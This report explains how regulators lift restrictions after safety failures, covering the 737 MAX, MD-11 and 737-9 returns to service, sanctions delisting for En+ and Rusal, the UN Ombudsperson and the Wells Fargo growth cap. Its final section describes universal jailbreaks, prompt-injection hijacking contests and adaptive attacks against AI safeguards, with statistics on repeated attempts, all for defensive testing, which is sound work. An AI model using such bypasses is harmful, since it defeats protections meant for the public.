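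The requirements about crew reaction reversed the reasoning of 2018, when the safeguard was a quick response from the pilots. They also exposed a hazard that the accident investigations had not identified. Boeing and the FAA found in a review that an extremely remote fault in a flight control computer could move the stabiliser and leave the crew little time to respond. Boeing had to add a monitor that detects false commands and stops them. If the FAA had told Boeing only to repair MCAS, this fault might well have stayed in the aircraft.

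### Who checked Boeing's work

More than 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked on the review full time, and the agency counted over 60,000 hours of work. That total included about 50 hours of the FAA's own flight or simulator tests and the analysis of more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests. Boeing did about 80 hours of testing for every hour the FAA did. The FAA could hardly have repeated all of Boeing's tests, but this ratio makes it important that they were honest and well designed.

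The FAA itself made every formal finding that the changes complied with its rules, instead of delegating some of them to Boeing's staff. It audited the software development twice, and its pilots flew certification tests with Boeing's pilots in the summer of 2020. Crews from four airlines took part in tests of workload and human error.

The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which casts doubt on part of this work. The FAA had misjudged these reaction times in 2018. The problem is probably less serious now than it would have been then, because the redesigned aircraft should no longer require pilots to react quickly.

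The FAA also asked a Technical Advisory Board to review the fix independently. Its members had played no part in the original certification of the MAX, but some came from the FAA. The others came from NASA, the Air Force and a Transportation Department research centre. The board began work in spring 2019, early enough for its advice to change the design. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency dealt with all the board's recommendations on the return to service before lifting the grounding.

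Other countries made their own decisions, since the country that registers an aircraft is responsible for its safety. Canada and the European Union cleared the MAX in January 2021. Both added a procedure that let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and the European regulator temporarily barred autopilot use for certain high-precision landings. China waited until December 2021. These reviews were only partly independent. All the authorities used the same data from Boeing, so a foreign regulator could catch a wrong conclusion drawn from a test more easily than a mistake in how the test was run.

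### Lifting the order and clearing an aircraft

On 18 November 2020 Dickson rescinded the grounding order, but this did not make any existing American MAX ready to fly. Under the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), a new airworthiness directive replaced the grounding order as soon as the government published the directive. It barred each of those aircraft from flying until its operator had completed a list of required tasks, so the single restriction on the whole fleet became a separate restriction on each aircraft.

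Operators had to install new software for the flight controls and displays, reroute some wiring and add the new crew procedures to the flight manual. They then had to test the angle-of-attack sensors and make an operational readiness flight to check the aircraft before it went back into service. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) put the fleet at 390 aircraft worldwide, 72 of them American. The FAA said it would review in person each aircraft that Boeing had built during the grounding before issuing a certificate.

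The Lion Air crash shows why approving the design was not enough. The design allowed one false reading to cause a disaster, but that reading came from a badly calibrated sensor on one aircraft. The required sensor test could find another such sensor, which a review of drawings or software would not, because it holds the sensor's vane at a known angle and checks the reading. Testing the sensors alone would have been just as inadequate, since a bird can break a good one in flight.

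Pilots also needed new training before they could fly the MAX. Boeing had worked hard to spare airlines the cost of simulator sessions, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older 737. But in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

### Objections to the return of the MAX

Some of the victims' relatives opposed the decision. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian crash, told travellers to avoid the MAX, which he considered more dangerous than other modern airliners. FlyersRights, a passenger group, sued for the technical documents so that its own experts could assess the fix. The FAA withheld much of the material as confidential business information, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2023.

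The FAA called its process transparent. It took public comments on the proposed directive and the training, and published a long explanation of the changes. Outsiders could follow the agency's reasoning but could not check the test data behind it, so the critics' objection had some merit.

The FAA also answered technical objections, including the suggestion that removing MCAS might be simpler than repairing it. It said that without MCAS the MAX would break the rules on how heavy the control column must feel, and that Boeing had not offered a comparable replacement. Tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS, which matters because the new software turns MCAS off when the sensors disagree.

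Another concern was that pilots might not be strong enough to move the stabiliser by hand. Once a crew switches off the electric motor, they must turn a wheel in the cockpit, and air pressure on the tail can make the wheel very stiff. The FAA required calculations and flight tests of the forces, and measured how much force pilots could apply on a mock-up. It concluded that the system complied with regulations up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed.

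The FAA left some contributing factors to others. Apart from the changes it had ordered for the MAX, its summary did not cover the airlines' maintenance or the effectiveness of their pilot training. Tests of the aircraft also could not show whether Boeing would be more open with its regulator the next time a simulator test went badly.

### The MD-11 returns before the investigation ends

On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo jet lost its left engine, along with the pylon that held the engine to the wing, as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. On 8 November the FAA grounded all MD-11s, and six days later it extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10, which have similar engine mounts. The order covered 167 American aircraft.

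The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) allowed an aircraft to return only after an inspection and any necessary repairs, using "a method approved by" the manager of one FAA branch. The directive identified who would decide but gave almost no indication of what that person would require. The FAA would have had difficulty being more specific four days after the accident, with the cause still under investigation. Still, outsiders had much less to check than they did with the seven results for the MAX.

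In January 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, reported that its laboratory had found fatigue cracks in a bearing in the pylon's rear mount. The cracks had started around the whole circumference of the bearing's outer ring, which sat inside two lugs, the metal loops that attach the pylon to the wing. After the ring cracked, the lugs cracked too, and they broke when the load on them was greatest, just as the aircraft left the ground. The engine swung up and passed over the fuselage, according to Aviation Week.

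Boeing had warned operators in 2011 that the bearing had failed on three aircraft, Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reported. But Boeing told them such a failure would not endanger a flight, and UPS never required the detailed inspections that might have found the cracks. At one point Boeing persuaded the FAA to lengthen the interval between required inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026).

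In May 2026, about six months after the grounding, the FAA approved Boeing's plan for returning the MD-11 to service. Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that airlines had to replace the bearing before an aircraft could fly. The plan also increased inspections of the engine mounts, according to AvGeekery's *MD-11 Return to Service*, which cites the Associated Press. FedEx, which had 29 MD-11s, said Boeing had completed qualification tests of the new bearing. FedEx resumed commercial MD-11 flights on 10 May, but UPS had already retired its MD-11s.

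By then investigators could explain fairly well how the engine had come off, but they had not issued a finding on why the bearing cracked or how much each company and the FAA had contributed. The NTSB held its public hearing on 19 and 20 May, after the first aircraft had returned. Officials from Boeing and the FAA admitted there that they had misunderstood the danger of a failed bearing. Lee (2026) reports in *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs* that UPS had found irregularities in the same bearing on three of its 26 other MD-11s. When the hearing closed, the NTSB (2026) left the record open for further exhibits. It did not expect to publish its final report until late 2026 or early 2027.

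In a letter of 24 April, Morgan McGarvey, who represents Louisville in Congress, urged the FAA to make the grounding permanent, citing the critical structural failure that had torn off the engine (McGarvey, 2026). The FAA approved the aircraft's return to service about two weeks later. It said publicly only that it had conducted an "extensive review", and referred further questions to Boeing and the airlines.

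There is a reasonable case for McGarvey's position. Most of the dead were on the ground and had nothing to gain from the flight. After UPS withdrew, only FedEx and Western Global Airlines still had MD-11 fleets, so a permanent grounding would have cost less than before. But FedEx wanted to fly its aircraft until 2032 to meet rising demand, and the part known to have failed was replaceable. The choice depends largely on whether the new bearing and extra inspections can be trusted, and the FAA gave the public little help in judging that.

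### When a fix can come before the cause

The MAX also returned to service before an investigation had ended. Ethiopia had published only preliminary and interim reports when the FAA lifted the grounding. Waiting for the final report, which came out in December 2022, would have extended the grounding by about two years.

A regulator can interrupt the events that lead to an accident without fully explaining it. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery failures. It let the aircraft return to service that April. By then Boeing had, among other changes, put the battery in a steel case that could contain a fire and vent the smoke outside, whatever made the battery overheat. The NTSB did not complete its investigation until November 2014.

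The new MD-11 bearing is a less complete fix. It should work if the old bearing's design or age caused the cracks, but if something else is overloading the mount, the new bearing could crack too. The repeat inspections offer some protection against this if cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time.

Suppose that a crack takes 4,000 flights to grow from detectable to dangerous, and that each inspection has an 80 per cent chance of finding it. Inspecting every 1,000 flights gives four chances to find the crack, and the probability of missing it every time is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. Inspecting every 4,000 flights gives one chance, and the probability of missing it is 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that missing the crack once does not make missing it again more likely. How fast cracks grow may also depend on the unsettled cause, which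 is a reason to inspect often at first and lengthen the interval only if inspections keep finding no cracks in the new bearings.

A regulator can know what caused a crash and still choose a safeguard that fails. Within days of the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew about the false sensor reading and the repeated MCAS commands. Its safeguard, a procedure for pilots, failed because nobody had established that ordinary crews could carry it out in time, and the first clear sign that they could not was another crash. A fix can reasonably come before the final report if engineers have tested it against the known sequence of failure and if routine checks would expose a mistake before it killed anyone. The redesigned MAX software met the first condition much better than the pilot procedure had. For the MD-11, whether routine checks would catch a mistake in time depends on inspection intervals and crack-growth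 data that the FAA did not explain when it announced the aircraft's return.

### The 737-9: safe aircraft from a doubtful factory

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that model. On 24 January it approved an inspection and maintenance process that each aircraft had to pass before returning to service (FAA, 2024).

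On the same day, the agency told Boeing that it would not allow any increase in MAX production, which limited the company to 38 aircraft a month. Mechanics could check one aircraft's door plugs within hours, but that was little evidence of whether the factory would build the next aircraft correctly. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines.

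## Judging whether an organisation has changed: sanctions and the Wells Fargo growth cap

A company that wants a regulator to lift a restriction has every reason to behave well until the regulator does, so its conduct under supervision may be a poor guide to its conduct afterwards. The regulator has to predict what people will do when nobody is checking. Tests of equipment don't have this problem, because a faulty sensor gives the same wrong reading in a test as in flight.

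Suppose a regulator thinks a company is equally likely to have reformed or to be pretending. A reformed company would get through a year of supervision without a violation 95 per cent of the time, and a careful pretender 80 per cent of the time. After a clean year, the chance that the company has reformed is 95 divided by 175, or 54 per cent, up only slightly from 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why regulators look for steps that a pretender would be reluctant to take, such as giving up votes or opening its email records.

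### Leaving the US sanctions list

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the main US sanctions lists. A full listing freezes any property under US jurisdiction and bars Americans from doing business with the person or company. OFAC says the goal is to change behaviour, which requires a way off the list, since people have little reason to reform if they will stay listed anyway. Its largest removal, according to Sanction Law's *OFAC Issues FAQs on Delisting Petitions*, covered 308 people and firms formerly tied to the Cali drug cartel. The cartel's business empire was defunct by then, so the change was much easier to believe than in most cases.

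A petition for removal from the sanctions list under 31 CFR 501.807 can argue that the listing had an insufficient basis or that circumstances have changed. OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* distinguishes the two by date. To show an insufficient basis, the petitioner needs evidence that existed before the listing, such as a director's earlier resignation. A director who resigned a week after the listing would have to argue changed circumstances. A petitioner listed on several grounds must answer all of them.

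The petitioner may also propose remedial steps. The eCFR text mentions corporate reorganisation and the resignation of people from a listed company, and it lets the majority owner of a blocked ship propose selling it and putting the proceeds into a frozen account. But OFAC does not accept proposed steps as a substitute for a change in circumstances. According to Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026), such steps work best alongside evidence that the conduct has stopped or is unlikely to recur. An owner who sells shares to get off the list may break the sanctions or expose the buyer to them, so OFAC tells petitioners to coordinate such sales with it in advance.

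OFAC asks mostly about money and contacts. Its *Reconsideration Request Form* requires individuals to give five years of addresses, jobs, income, telephone numbers and social media names. They must also list their property, bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and describe every relationship or contact with anyone else on an OFAC list. Companies must name their shareholders, directors, senior executives and subsidiaries. OFAC estimates that the form takes an hour to complete, which seems too low.

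Officials can compare the many answers to these questions with bank records or intelligence, and a false answer may be enough for a refusal. A petitioner who is only pretending to have changed therefore has to keep a long, detailed story consistent with records that other people hold. Officials still cannot learn from the answers what a petitioner intends.

OFAC must give its decision in writing but has no deadline (Chambers and Partners, *Sanctions 2026*, 2026). In 2017 it aimed to send a first questionnaire within 90 days and warned that several more might follow, according to ACSS (2017), an association of sanctions specialists. Because the rounds of questionnaires had been slowing decisions, OFAC opened an online portal in June 2026 that collects most of the answers at the start (OFAC, 2026). It still warns in its *Best Practices for Delisting Petitions* that a high volume of petitions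 may delay responses. OFAC can decline to meet a petitioner before it has finished its review. After a refusal, a petitioner can reapply at any time, but OFAC may point to its earlier decision unless the new petition contains new arguments or evidence.

A sanctioned company has to work out for itself what changes would be enough to get the sanctions lifted, unless it is important enough to negotiate. The sponsor of a drug trial under a clinical hold is much better off, because it receives a list of deficiencies and the regulator has 30 days to respond once it has addressed them.

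### The terms for En+ and Rusal

On 6 April 2018 OFAC put the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska on its main sanctions list, along with companies he owned or controlled. These included the holding company En+ and two businesses under it, the power company EuroSibEnergo and Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer. The price of aluminium soared. Rusal's subsidiaries in Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica and elsewhere would have faced imminent closure if OFAC had not issued temporary licences.

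The companies asked to be taken off the sanctions list, and En+'s chairman, the former British energy minister Gregory Barker, led their side through eight months of negotiation. The U.S. Treasury Department (2018) set out the result in a letter to Congress on 19 December. It wrote that the companies had not been the main target and that the aim was to cut Deripaska's ownership and end his control. Deripaska would stay on the list. The Treasury therefore had to decide only whether he could still control the companies, not whether he had reformed.

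| Route of control | What the companies agreed | What Deripaska kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in En+ | Stake cut from about 70 per cent to 44.95 per cent, with no later increase | The largest single stake |
| Votes in En+ | No more than 35 per cent; a trust votes the rest of his shares with the majority of other shareholders | The largest block of votes |
| En+ board | Eight independent directors out of 12, up from three | The right to nominate up to four |
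| Rusal board | Eight independent directors out of 14, up from six out of 18; the chairman leaves | No right to appoint anyone |
| Relatives and associates | Independent third parties vote their shares | Nothing formal, though they still own the shares |
| Money | No cash for the shares he gives up; dividends go into a frozen account | Any relief on debts that the shares had secured |

En+ Group (2019) explained how Deripaska's stake in the company fell. The company issued new shares, equal to 10.55 per cent of the enlarged total, to the Swiss commodities trader Glencore in exchange for Glencore's holding in Rusal. That alone would have diluted a 70 per cent stake to about 62.6 per cent. The remaining drop of 17 or 18 percentage points came from shares that the Russian state bank VTB took as collateral for loans and shares that Deripaska gave to a charitable foundation. Independent American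 trustees received the votes attached to both blocks.

OFAC also wrote continuing verification into the agreement. The companies had to certify every month that they were complying, audit their dealings with Deripaska, send OFAC their board minutes and quarterly reports, and give it advance notice of board changes. OFAC vetted the new directors and could object to later ones. These duties were to last as long as Deripaska remained on the list, and OFAC reserved the right to relist any of the companies after a material breach.

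Congress had 30 days to block the removal. On 16 January 2019 the Senate voted 57 to 42 in favour of advancing a resolution against it, with 11 Republicans joining the Democrats, according to Reuters' *Senate Backs End to Sanctions on Firms Tied to Deripaska* (2019), but the resolution needed 60 votes. The House of Representatives passed a similar resolution the next day by 362 to 53, but it had no effect without the Senate's approval. OFAC removed the three companies from the list on 27 January.

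### Had control really changed?

Barker argued that En+ had changed. Independent directors now held two-thirds of the seats on its board, and minority shareholders and the American trustees controlled nearly two-thirds of the votes. Deripaska could not take cash out or buy back control. A director who secretly took orders from him would also risk being sanctioned personally, which should frighten an international executive more than breaching company rules would.

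The senators who objected thought Deripaska could keep control of En+ without holding a majority of the shares himself. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Treasury Just Rolled Back Sanctions on Companies Linked to Putin Pal* reported Mark Warner as saying that he would still control such a company if he had his own managers in place and 40 or 45 per cent of the shares. Chuck Schumer added that Deripaska's former wife and her father also held shares. The German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* estimates that Deripaska and people with current or recent family links to him would together still own a majority of En+.

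The voting terms answer part of this, because the relatives could no longer vote their shares. But with 35 per cent of the votes, Deripaska can win without most of the other votes. The trust that votes his other 9.95 per cent must side with the majority of the remaining shareholders, who hold about 55 per cent. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, he needs a little over 15 of those 55 points, or roughly 27 per cent of the remaining shareholders' votes. He would need less if some shareholders did not vote. However, trustees whom OFAC had accepted held many of the remaining votes and had strong reasons not to help him.

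Informal influence is harder to rule out. An executive who has worked for the same owner for years may know what the owner wants without being told. In its letter, the Treasury promised that OFAC would watch for any sign that Deripaska was seeking "to influence" the companies. A commentary published with the signed *Agreement Between En+ Group PLC, UC Rusal, and OFAC on the Terms* suggests that the contract itself was less strict, because it distinguished influence from control.

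The limited early evidence favoured the companies. In March 2019 an outside firm checked the email and telephone records of a small group of Rusal executives and directors for contact with Deripaska, according to The Moscow Times (2019). This is a better test than a monthly certificate, because someone hiding contact can easily sign a certificate but would have trouble removing calls from a telephone company's records. Nobody announced what the audit had found. The Star's *Deal to save Rusal leaves billionaire Deripaska out in the cold* (2019) cited unnamed sources who said that executives and directors now avoided speaking to him directly. That August, the Treasury's inspector general wrote a memorandum on the delisting for a member of Congress but published only a one-page notice, Treasury OIG's *Placeholder for a Sensitive but Unclassified Memorandum* (2019).

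Deripaska probably lost the power to give orders, but it is much less clear whether people stopped doing what he wanted. Outsiders have never had the records that might settle the question.

The German Marshall Fund called the outcome a split decision and doubted that outsiders could tell whether OFAC might have got more. A complete exit by Deripaska and his family would have given greater certainty. But OFAC was in a "game of chicken", because a collapse of the talks could have disrupted aluminium markets and hurt Western economies where Rusal operated. In the lifting rule's terms, the cost of keeping the restriction (C) was very high and fell largely on third parties, so OFAC had reason to accept weaker proof. That cost also makes OFAC's threat to relist Rusal less convincing.

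### After the delisting

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put new pressure on the arrangement, but OFAC did not respond by relisting the three companies. Australia, Britain and the European Union, among others, have also sanctioned Deripaska, and in September 2022 American prosecutors charged him with conspiring to evade US sanctions, according to the U.S. Treasury Department (2024). The charge is an allegation against him personally.

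An Australian court case tested whether trade with Rusal still benefited Deripaska. A Queensland refinery, in which a Rusal subsidiary held a 20 per cent share, stopped supplying the subsidiary with alumina, the powder from which smelters make aluminium, and the subsidiary sued. In February 2024 the trial judge decided that supplying it would breach Australia's sanctions on Deripaska and another shareholder, Viktor Vekselberg, by making an asset available to them or for their benefit. But he also found that neither man was an "affiliate" of Rusal under the refinery's contract. In *Alumina and Bauxite Company Ltd v Queensland Alumina Ltd* (Moshinsky, Stewart and Button, 2024), the appeal court upheld the result because of a separate ban on exports that benefit Russia, without deciding either of those points.

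The trial judge's two findings are compatible. Deripaska's 44.95 per cent of En+, which planned to hold 56.88 per cent of Rusal, amounts to about a quarter of Rusal's value, regardless of who runs the company. The American agreement froze his dividends but left him with a stake that gains value when Rusal does well.

More recent criticism is about what Rusal does. *Sanctioned Russian Tycoons Are Still Profiting From Industries in Europe* (Corcoran, 2026), an opinion article, cites an investigation suggesting that alumina from Rusal's Irish refinery may end up with Russian arms manufacturers. Irish alumina exports to Russia have risen from $243 million to $376 million since the invasion. Corcoran accepts that none of this breaks EU rules. It does not breach OFAC's published terms either, because they covered who controlled Rusal and not where its metal went. A company can meet every exit condition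 and still do things that the regulator's government dislikes, if the conditions don't cover them.

### Reasons, review and the UN Ombudsperson

Rusal could negotiate because it knew why it was on the list, but other petitioners may not know why they were listed. OFAC will send a listed person a "courtesy document", a redacted list of the unclassified sources behind the listing, but some of the case may rest on classified material.

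In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets within days. Nobody gave him the evidence, and he had no independent body to appeal to. In *Kadi and Al Barakaat* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The court accepted that officials need not warn a person before freezing his money, because he could then move it. But it held that they must give him their reasons afterwards, so that he can reply and a court can review the decision.

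The Court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of reasons, received his comments and kept him on the list. He sued again and won. In its final judgment, in July 2013, the Court held that at least one sufficiently specific reason must rest on a solid factual basis. Most of the reasons in Kadi's case were specific enough to answer, but the authorities had produced no evidence to support them.

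People under sanctions need to know the specific reasons for them, whether they want to show that they have changed or that officials made a mistake. A man cannot show that he has stopped supporting terrorism if that is all officials accuse him of, but if they accuse him of paying a named charity through a named bank, he can show that he cut his ties with the charity or never had any. A company that must answer an order against its AI model also needs specific reasons.

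The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, after the first of these judgments and under pressure from governments that feared more. The Ombudsperson reviews petitions from people and organisations on what is now the ISIL (Islamic State) and Al-Qaida list. The office does not cover other UN sanctions, such as those that returned against Iran in 2025.

In each case, the Ombudsperson's office first spends four months collecting information from governments and UN experts. The Ombudsperson then has two months to put the allegations to the petitioner, usually in person, and hear the answers. The Ombudsperson can extend either period by two months. After the dialogue, the Ombudsperson sends a report with a recommendation to the sanctions committee, which has the same 15 member states as the Security Council.

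Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge and the first Ombudsperson, set the test for these reports, which is whether there is enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. This standard is lower than a criminal court's because the sanctions are meant to prevent harm, not to punish a crime. The Ombudsperson applies it to the facts at the time of the review, so someone who did support Al-Qaida in 2001 can succeed by showing that he has since broken with it. An interview lets the Ombudsperson probe his account in a way that a written form does not.

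Since 2011, when the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone from the list, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report unless all 15 members agree to keep them or one member has the question sent to the Security Council for a decision. Previously, a single member could keep a person on the list by withholding consent. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the listing, it stays. The petitioner therefore still has to persuade the Ombudsperson, who did not make the listing. Once the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end if the committee does nothing, whereas under the Abbott decree the factory stayed shut as long as the FDA did not respond.

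Petitioners had won roughly seven in ten of the cases that completed the process, according to figures the office had published by the early 2020s. That rate is high for people whom governments had linked to terrorism. It may be high because many petitioners had changed, or because many listings were weak or out of date. The figure doesn't show which, since the Ombudsperson asks only whether there is a basis for the listing now. People with hopeless cases may also not apply. Kadi came off the UN list in October 2012 after an Ombudsperson review, nine months before his final victory in court.

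### Wells Fargo: adopting a reform and keeping it

The Ombudsperson usually judges one person's ties, whereas the US Federal Reserve had to judge a bank with more than 200,000 employees. Under pressure to meet sales targets, staff at Wells Fargo had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers had not asked for, by the bank's later estimate. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over several years by the time regulators fined it in 2016. Dismissals on that scale were evidence that the fault lay with the targets and with the managers and directors who had left them in place.

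On 2 February 2018 the Fed ordered Wells Fargo not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Customers kept their accounts and the bank could go on lending, so the restriction did little immediate harm to the public. It cost the bank more each year as its rivals grew. The Fed could therefore wait, which OFAC could not do with Rusal.

The exit conditions were mostly about process. The bank had 60 days to submit one plan to make its board's oversight more effective and another to improve its management of compliance and operational risk. Once the Fed had approved the plans, the bank had to adopt and carry them out, and an independent firm had to review the work. The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for that review, which the bank missed by years. Reuters reported in December 2018 that the Fed had sent the plans back as inadequate, and in March 2020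 the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee described the bank's repeated failures to give regulators acceptable plans. The bank's chair and another director resigned that month, days before they were due to testify.

The Fed made one exception to the cap, in April 2020, when it let the bank exceed the limit for emergency pandemic loans to small businesses on condition that it give up the profits from them. The Fed partly lifted the restriction to meet a public need, as with the early return of Abbott's special formulas, and did not present the exception as a sign of reform.

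The order called for two independent reviews. The first, on whether the bank had made the required improvements, had to come before the Fed lifted the cap. The second, on their "efficacy and sustainability", would come after. This sequence makes practical sense because the bank's controls cannot be tested against the temptation that growth brings until the bank is free to grow. The drawback is that the Fed would give up its strongest means of pressure before it knew whether the improvements would last.

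The long delay reduced this problem. Suppose an unreformed bank has a serious new failure once every two years on average, at random times. It would have a 61 per cent chance of getting through one year without a failure, but only a 3 per cent chance of getting through seven. A long clean record is therefore much better evidence of reform than a short one, provided that failures come to light and an unreformed bank could not deliberately avoid them for the whole period.

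In December 2022, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. In September 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency found deficiencies in the bank's controls against money laundering. Such findings could mean that the reforms had failed, or that a bank with better controls and closer supervision was finding old faults. One way to tell which is to check when each fault began and who found it. A fault that began after the reforms and that outsiders discovered is stronger evidence of failure than an older one that the bank's own staff reported.

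The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. It said the bank had made substantial progress and met all the conditions for removing the cap, including the first independent review. The Fed did not publish that review, so the public had to rely on the regulator's judgement, much as it had with the audit of Rusal.

The Fed lifted only the growth cap that day. The order's requirements on governance and risk management remained in force until the bank met the separate conditions for ending them, and it still had to pass the second review. The Fed's decision did not affect the bank's separate 2024 agreement with the Comptroller on money laundering controls.

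## Testing whether an AI safeguard is strong enough

Engineers can test an AI safeguard directly, as they tested the new software on the 737 MAX, but the result may not last. A safeguard that works today can fail next month, without having changed, because somebody has thought of a new way to bypass it.

Before restoring an AI capability, a regulator needs to know whether the reported bypass still works, whether close variants of it work, and whether attackers have other ways around the safeguard. The answers determine p, the chance that the safeguard fails, in the rule for lifting a restriction. The harm, H, depends on how much a successful attacker could do beyond what other tools already allow. The regulator also needs to know how many harmless requests the safeguard blocks.

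The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to start by stating what their safeguards must achieve, and against which attackers. Testers can try to disprove a claim that the safeguards prevent users from planning cyberattacks, but they can't do this with a policy that only forbids it. The developer then lists the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, including some from outsiders, and plans regular retests.

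### The reported bypass and its variants

The reported bypass is the easiest thing to check, because testers can run it again. Before releasing its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computer-chip time to search for universal jailbreaks, bypasses that work on many different harmful requests. With the safeguards on, the most effective jailbreak let an attacker complete 10 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks. After further changes to the safeguards, its success rate fell to zero, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

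The zero applies to one attack. UK AISI tested the most capable of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. If a regulator's only condition for lifting a restriction were that the company fix the reported jailbreaks, the company could meet it while similar ones still worked.

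A developer can train a classifier on every attack variant it has seen, so a good score on those variants is weak evidence that the classifier will catch new ones. A regulator should therefore ask people who did not work on the fix to write new variants, and should withhold some of those variants from the company.

A fix that addresses a whole class of attack is more reassuring about variants than a patch for one example. Testers from UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, developed a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's standard detection methods missed. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class. A new design still needs fresh tests, because it may have gaps that the old one lacked.

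Bypasses that worked on other companies' models are also worth trying. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models by planting malicious instructions in material the models would read. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. Hijacking differs from misuse by the model's own user, but misuse bypasses seem likely to transfer between models in a similar way.

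### A hundred attempts

An attacker who keeps trying can still get past a classifier that blocks 99 per cent of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a slightly higher block rate for the bypass that led to that model's restriction.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can make the true chance lower or higher. If the classifier gives the same verdict on all similar prompts, 100 similar attempts are little better than one, and the attacker's chance of success may be nearer 1 per cent than 63 per cent. But if the attacker learns enough from the first 50 failures to double the chance of success on each later attempt, to 2 per cent, the overall chance rises to 78 per cent.

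The company can also limit the number of attempts. If it bans an account after ten blocked attempts and the attacker cannot open another, the attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before the ban.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) provides data for a rough check of the calculation. The researchers recruited 127 remote workers in the United States to make a small OpenAI model break instructions it was meant to follow, and asked them to refine their attacks as they went. The workers succeeded in 1.5 per cent of attempts. They made about 33 attempts per task on average and succeeded in 36 per cent of tasks, compared with the 39 per cent expected if attempts were independent. Against a version trained to resist such attacks, they succeeded in 0.4 per cent of attempts and 12 per cent of tasks, compared with about 19 per cent of tasks expected if attempts were independent.

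The shortfall suggests the successful attempts clustered on the easier tasks. Even so, a model that withstood 98.5 per cent of attempts failed on more than a third of the tasks.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

A regulator might ask for a long run of tests with no failures. If the safeguard fails with probability p in each test, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests with no failures, the upper bound is about 1 per cent.

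Even if a safeguard passes 300 tests without a failure, an attacker could still have a 63 per cent chance of beating it in 100 tries. To be confident that 100 independent attempts had less than a 5 per cent chance of success, the regulator would need to show that the safeguard fails less than about 0.05 per cent of the time, which would take nearly 6,000 tests without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble a random sample of what the safeguard will face in use, but attackers do not choose their prompts at random. If one kind of prompt in 10,000 gets through, 300 random tests have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. An attacker who searches until they find it can use it every time and share it with others, so for those people the failure rate is close to 100 per cent.

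*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) cites research on a broad set of recent defences that had failure rates near zero on fixed tests. Attackers who adapted to the design of each defence beat them more than 90 per cent of the time.

Developers pay people to attack a safeguard and count the vulnerabilities those people find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests of several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

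Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against an older design, and two in 226,000 against a newer one that judges each answer together with the request that led to it. The rate per query fell by about half, but if the designs were equally strong, the newer one would still do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

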